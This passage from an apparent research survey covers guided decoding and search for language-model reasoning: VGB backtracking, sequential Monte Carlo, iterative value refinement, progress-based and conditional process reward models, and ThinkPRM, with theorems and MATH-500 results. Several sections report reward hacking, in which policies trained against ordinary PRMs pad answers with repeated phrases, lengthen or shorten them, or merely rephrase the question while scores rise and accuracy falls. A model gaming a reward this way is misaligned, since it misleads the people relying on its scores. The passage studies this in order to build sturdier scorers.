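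H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ),

leaving out constants and slower-growing factors. Unlike ordinary token-level guidance, whose small errors can build up over a long answer, VGB reaches any chosen accuracy without needing a better scorer for longer answers.

With exact values, the weight for going back equals the total weight for going forward, so the walk moves in each direction equally often and takes about H² moves to cover H steps. It may also stop at an unfinished prefix and have to be rerun, and about H repetitions bring the total to H³. Making the walk stay longer at finished answers would reduce the total to about H². That is 400 moves for a 20-step solution but a million for a 1,000-token answer, so in practice each move would have to cover a block of text.

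The assumption about intermediate scores is strong. A scorer that is off by a factor of 2 multiplies the limit by 16. If the scorer gives 0.5 to a prefix that leads to a correct answer once in 1,000 continuations, it is off by a factor of 500, which multiplies the limit by more than 60 billion. The long-run proportions would still be right, but the guarantee would be useless.

A second theorem requires only that relative errors be small on average over prefixes drawn from the target, and it doesn't need the exact final reward. Its limit grows with H⁵, and it no longer promises a distribution close to the target. It says that, for all but a fraction δ of the target's answers, VGB's probability is lower than the target's by at most a factor of

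48 × H × (1 + ε)² / δ.

With 20 steps, errors of a factor of 2 and δ = 10%, this factor is 38,400.

Even the average-case assumption requires more than ordinary training provides, since that training makes a scorer accurate only on text the policy usually writes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, without an exact final reward, no algorithm can succeed given only small average errors on such text. The serious errors can all lie on prefixes that the policy rarely writes but that are common in the target. These prefixes resemble the ones that only a search produces.

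### Small tests of backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB mainly on how faithfully it reproduces a target. They first trained value models for the artificial task with the letters a, b and c. VGB's output was closer to the target than that of token-level guidance, and its advantage grew with the length of the answer. In another artificial task, where only some positions gave the scorer useful information about earlier choices, VGB also found a correct answer faster.

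They then trained a small language model on balanced brackets and had it complete an unusual opening of only round brackets. They compared VGB with two block-by-block methods, best-of-N and rejection sampling, over many block sizes and numbers of candidates. No setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

When Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write valid test cases for a Python function, VGB reproduced the target's mix of test lengths better than token-level guidance did, with an error of 69.8 (standard error about 8) compared with 92.2 (about 7). The two methods did about equally well on the types of objects in the tests and on the share of distinct tests. VGB also produced more coherent sentences when it had to avoid the letter "e", without using a trained scorer.

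The program in these tests stopped at the first finished answer. This saves time but can bias the result, so the theorem does not strictly apply. VGB usually used more computation than the alternatives. None of the tests used a PRM on mathematical reasoning, so they do not show how VGB would handle the overrated steps that cause problems in search.

### When sequential Monte Carlo succeeds

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that sequential Monte Carlo can also tolerate imperfect intermediate scores. Like VGB's main theorem, their analysis assumes an exact final reward. Two quantities then determine how many particles it needs. C is the largest factor by which the target makes any next step more likely than the policy does. D measures the scorer's error:

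D = average(score / true value) × average(true value / score) − 1,

where both averages are over prefixes from the target, and D is its largest value at any step. If the scorer overrates every prefix by the same factor, D is zero. With N particles and H steps, the distance between the output and the target is at most

√(H² × C × (D + 1) / N).

For a 20-step answer with C = 4 and D = 1, guaranteeing a distance of 10% takes 320,000 particles. Experiments typically use 32, so the theorem can't explain their success, though it identifies what should make the task easier or harder.

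Under the average-case assumption, this is a stronger guarantee than VGB's, because it keeps the whole output close to the target. Sequential Monte Carlo is also easier to run quickly, because it extends all its prefixes at once and finishes in H rounds, while VGB makes at least H² moves one after another. If every score is within a fixed factor of the truth, rerunning sequential Monte Carlo with a random acceptance test at the end makes its distance from the target shrink exponentially as the number of particles grows, much as VGB's distance shrinks with the number of moves.

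Resampling can drop good prefixes by chance because the population has a limited number of places. Even with a perfect scorer, sequential Monte Carlo can therefore need a number of particles that grows with √H, while token-level guidance needs only one prefix. Golowich and colleagues' modified version picks a prefix at random, extends it, and accepts the extension with a probability proportional to the new score divided by the old one. It repeats this until the population is full. With a perfect scorer, this version needs only one particle.

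They also prove that the number of particles must grow with the number of steps, H, for any particle method that chooses survivors without using later scores. If scores are off by a constant factor, log H / (4 log log H) particles are too few once H is large enough. This limit matters more in theory than in practice, since for 1,000 steps the formula gives less than one particle.

### Better sampling without better accuracy

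Golowich and colleagues tested the theory on a task with a known target. They had Qwen3-0.6B write under one prompt and used the same model's output under another prompt as the target, so they could calculate the exact value of every prefix. They then made the scorer less accurate or moved the two prompts further apart. With 32 particles, each change increased the sampling error, as the theorem predicts.

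A small Qwen2.5 policy was run 100 times per problem on MATH-500 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. With 32 particles, sequential Monte Carlo did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, so its higher average does not hide large losses on other problems. Results on AIME were similar.

However, the theory did not predict accuracy on mathematics. On ten MATH-500 problems, Golowich and colleagues made the PRM's scores more or less extreme and measured the error D for each version. A larger D often went with higher accuracy. They suspect that extreme scores remove more wrong prefixes but also some correct approaches. Losing those approaches makes the sampler less faithful, but a user who needs only one correct answer doesn't need all of them.

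This result weakens the case for sampling for its own sake. If sharper selection improves accuracy, particle methods may help because they keep several prefixes, not because they approximate the target distribution well. The ten problems don't show how much selection could be sharpened before overrated steps dominated it.

### A sampler that rewrites weak duplicates

In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add a limited form of backtracking to sequential Monte Carlo. They call their method training-free because it leaves the policy unchanged and trains no new value model, although it uses an existing PRM for mathematics.

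The method keeps 16 prefixes and extends them in blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics or 64 for code. When the effective sample size falls too low, it resamples the prefixes and then looks for duplicates with low rewards. For each one, the policy generates an alternative last block. The method samples two continuations of each version of the prefix and accepts the new block with a probability that depends on how the two versions compare in reward, likelihood and estimated future reward. It always accepts a new block that compares favourably and sometimes accepts one that doesn't. This is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a standard way to explore alternatives while preserving a target distribution.

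The table shows MATH-500 accuracy in percent. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that retrains the policy.

| Policy | Single answer | Best-of-N | Resampling only | Full method | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 68.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 36.2 | 42.0 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 49.2 |

The best-of-N figures come from earlier work on sampling without rewards, so resampling alone is the fairer baseline. The full method beats it by 2.6 to 8.8 points with the same PRM and number of particles. However, the full method also generates extra continuations and replacement blocks, and the reported scores are not adjusted for that extra computation.

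Markovic-Voronov and colleagues did vary the token budget on the HumanEval programming problems. With Qwen2.5-7B on 82 problems, resampling alone levelled off at 73%, while the full method kept improving to 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. But the reward here came from running unit tests, with a smaller bonus for valid syntax. A method that can run tests during the search is much less prone to overoptimization, so these results do not show that search with a learned scorer would keep improving up to the same budget.

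### When the final reward is also learned

VGB's main theorem and the guarantee for sequential Monte Carlo both rely on an exact final reward to cancel intermediate errors. If a learned scorer r̂ supplies the final reward, then by the same mathematics the methods sample answers in proportion to P(y) × r̂(y). They still correct scoring errors on partial answers, but they reproduce every scoring error on finished ones.

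Random drawing gives no protection when the scorer only approves or rejects. A draw from the target is an ordinary policy answer that the scorer has approved, and best-of-N returns the same thing once N is large. Both methods therefore reach the same limit, which was 38% in the earlier example of false approvals.

The trap example shows that graded scores make a difference. In it, 12% of the policy's 20-step answers are correct, 18% contain a trap and 70% are plainly wrong. If the final scorer gives these groups 0.9, 1.0 and 0.05, an exact draw from the target is correct 34% of the time and trapped 56% of the time, whatever the budget. The step-level search was correct 57% of the time with two candidates per step, but only 4% of the time with 16. Exact sampling therefore avoids the search's drop in accuracy at large budgets, but it is less accurate than a small search with the same flawed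 scorer.

Sharpening the target brings back the risk of overoptimization, as raising a guidance weight does. Choosing the top-scoring particle at the end has a similar effect, because the last stage is then best-of-N over the surviving answers, and its selection grows stronger with the number of particles. Giannone and colleagues choose the final answer this way, as do Golowich and colleagues when they compare sequential Monte Carlo with best-of-N.

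Checking final answers with a program removes the problem, but best-of-N can use the same program. Resampling and backtracking then help mainly by reducing the number of attempts needed when the policy rarely succeeds.

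## Training scorers for use in search

Errors in the final scorer still affect a search that resamples or backtracks, and uncertainty estimates don't detect errors that all versions of a scorer share, so other remedies change the scorer itself. Researchers have trained scorers on text produced by a search, changed what the scorers predict, and had them reason in writing before scoring. Any of these changes can raise average accuracy without reducing overoptimization, so the most informative tests increase the search budget or the guidance weight.

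### Retraining on guided text

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, point out that value models usually learn only from answers that the policy wrote without guidance. Their remedy, iterative value refinement, works in rounds:

1. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A value model learns to predict the final score from every prefix of those answers.
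3. The value model guides the policy, with a guidance weight of 2, as it writes new answers.
4. The reward model scores the new answers, and the value model trains on them. Steps 3 and 4 can then repeat.

The policy never changes. In a dialogue test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and a beam search over blocks of text, the average reward was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. On summaries, retraining on guided text added much less, raising the reward from 4.25 to 4.3. The policy alone scored 3.2 on summaries.

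The same reward model labelled the training data and graded these results, so they can't show whether the search was exploiting that model's errors. In a separate check, GPT-4 preferred the guided dialogue responses to the policy's own in 77.5% of comparisons, compared with 68.5% for the best earlier value model. This check doesn't separate the rounds, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from retraining.

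Liu, Li and colleagues did not vary the search budget in their round-by-round tests, but they did vary the guidance weight for the finished method. On summaries, the reward under three earlier methods fell once the divergence from the policy exceeded 0.4. With iterative refinement, the reward was still about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8, where the earlier methods were below 3.2. If we treat the reward model as the truth and the value model as the proxy, this resembles Gao and colleagues' test, and the new training seems to extend the range in which guidance is safe. Sampling four answers per prompt may explain some of the difference.

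### Why each round changes the right values

The value of a prefix depends on how the policy will complete the answer. Once a value model guides the policy, its completions change, so the values the model learned are out of date.

Retraining can help in Rohatgi and colleagues' example, where each answer is 20 binary digits. Without guidance, an opening 1 has the higher value, but only an opening 0 can lead to the full reward. A program that samples each digit in proportion to its probability times its value opens with 0 one time in three, and those answers earn the full reward. After retraining on these answers, an opening 0 has a value of 1, and the program chooses it 99.8% of the time in the next round.

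A scorer retrained on the beam search's own output would never learn this. The search keeps only prefixes that open with 1, so the new training data contain no answers that open with 0. Training on what a search visits works only if the search sometimes tries prefixes that the scorer underrates.

With exact values and enough data on every prefix, guided sampling eventually stops changing between rounds. The reward of a finished answer never changes, so guidance at the last token is final after the first round. The values one token from the end therefore become final in the second round, those two tokens from the end in the third, and so on back to the start.

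A real value model learns from a limited sample, so it has no such guarantee. Each round steers the policy towards text that was rare in the previous round's data, and some of that text will have scores that are too high. Liu, Li and colleagues argue informally that guided text is closer to what the best possible policy would write, but they do not prove convergence. Their dialogue gains of roughly 0.3 and then 0.05 are consistent with convergence, though three rounds are little evidence. A more direct test would measure, after each round, how well the value model predicts rewards on text written under its guidance.

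The training data also need bad examples. In a test of resistance to harmful requests, Liu, Li and colleagues trained one value model on answers from a safety-trained Llama 3 model and another on answers from an uncensored version. The second value model worked better with both policies. It raised the uncensored policy's rate of safe answers from 65.3% to 86.2%, while the first raised it to 81.0%. They suggest that this is because the uncensored model's answers were more varied. Those answers probably also included more of the unsafe text that a scorer has to recognise.

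### Retraining the policy as well

*ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) alternates tree search with training of the policy and the value model. In each round, the value model guides a tree search on questions with known answers. The policy then trains on the correct solutions, and the value model trains on labels from the search trees.

A step counts as right if some branch from it reaches the correct answer. If the prefix had value v and m steps remain after the new one, a right step adds

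(1 − v) / (m + 1)

and a wrong step subtracts it. In the baker's problem, a correct three-step solution therefore has values of 0.33, 0.67 and 1. An opening line that only restates the problem still leaves three steps to go, so it gets 0.25. If the second line is "60 × 2 = 120 dollars" and no branch from it reaches 104, the number of remaining steps stays at two and the value falls from 0.33 to 0.11.

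Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues ran two rounds with three policies. The table gives each policy's accuracy on MATH without search, in percent.

| Policy | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8 | 31.4 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.9 |

All three policies improved in both rounds on the average of MATH and two other benchmarks, but only Llama improved in both rounds on MATH alone. Much of Llama's first-round gain may come from learning the expected format, since the untrained model scored 30.0% with a few worked examples in its prompt. There is no sign in the results that the process had settled after two rounds.

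Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues also measured search accuracy on MATH at different token budgets. After one round of training, the search did not always beat a majority vote. After more training, it beat the vote at nearly every budget, and its highest accuracy was 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for the vote. Because training had changed both the policy and the scorer, the improvement may have come from either or both.

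When the policy and value model are trained together, the value model lags one round behind, because it learns from trees the old policy generated but must score the new policy's text. Known answers limit the resulting errors, since an overrated branch that ends in a wrong answer can get a low label. But the labels cover only prefixes on or next to a path that reached the correct answer. If overrated steps lead the entire search away from that answer, the question adds nothing to the value model's training data, and the worst failures go uncorrected.

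### Scoring a step by its progress

Setlur and colleagues change what the scorer predicts. They rank candidates by

chance of success + α × progress.

The chance of success is the probability that the policy succeeds after taking the new step. Progress is how much the step raises the chance that a separate policy, called the *prover*, succeeds, and α is the weight given to progress. A convenient prover is a best-of-K version of the policy with a perfect judge. If the policy succeeds from a prefix with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

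Suppose a search keeps two prefixes per round, and the policy generates two continuations of each. The policy succeeds 60% of the time from prefix A and 20% of the time from prefix B. With K = 4 and α = 1, the scores are as follows.

| Candidate | Chance before | Chance after | Prover's progress | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| A, second continuation | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.46 |
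| B, first continuation | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.28 | 0.68 |
| B, second continuation | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.11 | 0.04 |

Ranking by chance of success keeps both continuations of A, although both lowered that chance. The combined score keeps the first continuation of each prefix.

The combined score is sometimes the worse choice. If the policy finished the answers on its own and they succeeded independently, keeping both continuations of A would solve the problem 78% of the time, compared with 73% for keeping one from each prefix. Keeping B helps if continuations of the same prefix tend to fail together, or if the search can build on B's progress in later rounds.

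The choice of prover also matters. A best-of-32 prover would succeed at least 99% of the time from every prefix in the table, so progress would be close to zero and the ranking would again depend on the probability of success. Setlur and colleagues saw a related problem in reinforcement learning, where using a strong prover's values as rewards produced policies that only rephrased the question.

According to one theorem, a good prover for reinforcement learning distinguishes between the policy's steps and does not disagree too strongly with the policy's own values. In the theorem's idealised setting, however, rewarding progress and rewarding value lead to the same update. The theorem therefore helps in choosing a prover but doesn't show that progress is a better guide than value.

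Setlur and colleagues tested search on MATH with Gemma 2 policies of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using beams of up to 128 prefixes and three continuations of each. Search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. It was also more compute-efficient, by 1.5 to 5 times according to the paper's abstract and 5 to 10 times according to its detailed results. It was about eight times as efficient as beam search that used only the chance of success.

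With the smallest policy, a best-of-4 prover beat both weaker and stronger provers at every beam width. With the 27-billion-parameter policy, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the policy itself. The combined score also gave higher coverage than independent sampling, whereas Yu, Li and Wang's value-guided search fell behind sampling at larger budgets. This is good evidence that progress scores preserve useful variety as the search grows.

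Progress scores can still reward mistakes. If the scorers overrate a new step by the same amount e in both terms, its combined score is too high by (1 + α)e. The progress bonus disappears in the next round, when progress is measured from the inflated value, much as old scores cancel in particle filtering. But in a narrow beam, the overrated step may already have displaced good ones.

### Tying step scores to the final answer

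*Conditional reward modelling*, the method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trains a scorer to predict when a solution goes wrong. At each step t, it estimates the probability hₜ that this step puts the correct answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The score of a prefix is the probability that this has not happened yet:

S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ).

Training raises the score of the whole solution if its final answer is correct. Otherwise, it lowers that score and teaches the model to locate the failure at the first step labelled wrong. Lightman and colleagues also multiplied step probabilities, but their training did not require the product to match the final result.

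Suppose a solution to the baker's problem calculates 60 rolls (h = 0.02), multiplies by 2 dollars without subtracting the unsold rolls (h = 0.60), and then gives the answer as 120 (h = 0.02). The prefix scores are 0.98, 0.39 and 0.38. An ordinary PRM might score the steps 0.98, 0.40 and 0.98, so a search that used only the latest step's score would no longer penalize the mistake after the third step.

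The paper's description of S as the probability of eventually reaching the correct answer is accurate only for finished solutions. Before the first step, S equals 1 however hard the problem is. For a partial answer, it estimates whether success is still possible rather than how likely the policy is to succeed. S also can't rise, so a solution that corrects a mistake never regains its earlier score.

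The detailed results include a test of selection strength in which the search, with 20 candidates per step, either keeps all 20, which amounts to best-of-20, or keeps fewer and generates several continuations of each. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy, in percent, for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and scorers built on a 7-billion-parameter model. The ranking PRM learns only the order of steps within a solution, and the implicit PRM learns only from final results.

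| Scorer | Keep 20 of 20 | Keep 10 of 20 | Keep 5 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 56.3 | 59.5 | 58.8 |
| Ordinary PRM | 56.7 | 59.9 | 57.1 |
| Ranking PRM | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Implicit PRM | 54.2 | 52.7 | 49.5 |
| Conditional reward model | 57.8 | 61.4 | 62.9 |

As selection became stricter, accuracy fell steadily with the implicit PRM and rose steadily with the conditional model. Results varied by 0.3 to 2.4 points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. At 100 candidates, the conditional model's accuracy was about the same whether the search kept 50 prefixes (63.8%) or 10 (64.1%). The benefit was smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy was 41.0% at both 8 and 100 candidates.

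The paper tests for reward hacking with reinforcement learning instead of search. When the reward came from an ordinary or ranking PRM, the score rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the trained policy filled its answers with repeated phrases. With the conditional model, training remained stable and the policy reached 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 76.2% for a reward based on the known final answers.

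The conditional model's reward for a step is log(1 − h), which is never positive, so adding steps can't raise the total. This can't fully explain why the model resists reward hacking, because taking the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores also led to reward hacking, this time with very short answers. The results show that the scorer withstands strong optimization, but a trained policy can learn to write text that a search over a fixed policy would almost never find.

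### Larger budgets with the same labels

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, score a prefix by its *gain*, which is how much it raises the success rate of six small models compared with starting from scratch. Their scorer learns from pairs of prefixes for the same problem. Both prefixes in a pair have the same success rate from scratch, so subtracting it doesn't change the comparison and can't be why the scorer works. The scorer is in effect a value model whose labels average over several policies, which may keep it from learning patterns specific to any one policy.

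They tested it in beam search with 4 to 100 candidates. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Scorer | 4 candidates | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 43.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| Ranking PRM | 42.8 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Conditional reward model | 50.2 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 65.6 |
| Gain-based scorer | 57.4 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 73.6 |

With the ordinary PRM, accuracy at 100 candidates was far below the 49.9% that Puri and colleagues measured for a single answer from a Llama policy of the same size. On Gaokao2023, its accuracy also fell between 20 and 100 candidates, from 41.0% to 27.0% with Llama and from 61.6% to 42.3% with Qwen2.5-3B. The ordinary PRM and the conditional model both learned from Math-Shepherd labels, so faulty labels alone can't explain the fall. The gain-based scorer had different training data, which may explain part of its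 lead.

The ordinary PRM does not always collapse this way. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, which also used a Llama-3.1-8B policy, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data scored 37.9% with 4 candidates and 39.5% with 100. The two studies built their scorers on different models. Neither reports the learned scores of the selected answers, which would show whether the score kept rising as accuracy fell.

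Zhou and colleagues did reproduce the collapse in reinforcement learning. Ordinary and ranking PRMs rewarded longer and longer answers while accuracy dropped, but training with the gain-based scorer remained stable.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also trains a scorer on both step labels and final answers. Its search always keeps four prefixes but raises the number of continuations of each from 4 to 12, so selection becomes stronger as the budget grows. The new scorer did best overall. At 12 continuations, its larger version beat a value model trained only on final answers by 4.9 points on both MATH-500 and Gaokao. This comparison is between scorers at the same budget, so it gives little evidence of how much selection either scorer could withstand.

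### Scorers that reason before they score

A *generative PRM* writes out its check of a solution before giving a verdict. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built one called ThinkPRM. A reasoning model first wrote checks of solutions from PRM800K, and the researchers kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. They then trained smaller reasoning models to write similar checks. After each check, the program asks whether the solution is correct and calculates

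score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

from the probabilities that the model gives to the two words.

Training was necessary because an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to give a usable verdict on more than half of the solutions. When Khalifa and colleagues trained on checks that were right only about the final answer, beam search did clearly worse, even with almost twice as many examples.

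"Process Reward Models That Think" tested guided search on 100 MATH-500 problems with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. The search kept up to 16 prefixes and generated four continuations of each. Search guided by the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM was about 5 points more accurate than search guided by an ordinary PRM built on the same model, although the ordinary PRM had trained on about 90 times as many step labels. At 16 prefixes, ThinkPRM beat the best existing PRM tested by more than 7 points. Averaging four ThinkPRM checks per prefix added more than 5 points.

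A 5-point lead on 100 problems is a difference of five problems. The number of prefixes in this test grew only to 16, well below the budgets at which other scorers have failed. A best-of-N test on 86 physics questions, outside the training subject, went up to 32 answers per question. At 32 answers, the ordinary PRM's accuracy dropped substantially, and ThinkPRM finished 8 points ahead.

These comparisons give each method the same number of prefixes or answers, so they don't account for a large difference in compute. ThinkPRM's checks were typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Suppose a search with 16 prefixes and four continuations of each takes eight steps of 50 tokens. The policy writes 25,600 tokens, while ThinkPRM writes between 0.5 and 2.6 million tokens across 512 checks. By Wei and colleagues' formula, scoring then takes 10 to 50 times as much compute as the policy. An ordinary PRM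 of the same size that reused its earlier computation would take about half as much compute as the policy, so the same total compute would allow a search 7 to 34 times as large. Checks of short prefixes may be shorter, but averaging four checks would quadruple the compute used for scoring.

Some scoring problems remain even when the scorer reasons. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so many candidates can have nearly the same top score. Once ThinkPRM labels a step incorrect, it is more likely to label later steps incorrect.

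Most evidence on other generative PRMs comes from ranking finished answers. *Linking Process to Outcome* tested two of them against its conditional model in best-of-16 on MATH-500. R-PRM scored 51.2%, GenPRM scored 55.2%, and the conditional model scored 56.4% without writing any reasoning.

The language-model judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* gave steady gains in guided search, but the search kept about a quarter of the candidates at every budget (1 of 4, 2 of 8 or 5 of 20). Larger budgets therefore mostly made the search broader, with little extra selection pressure on the judge.
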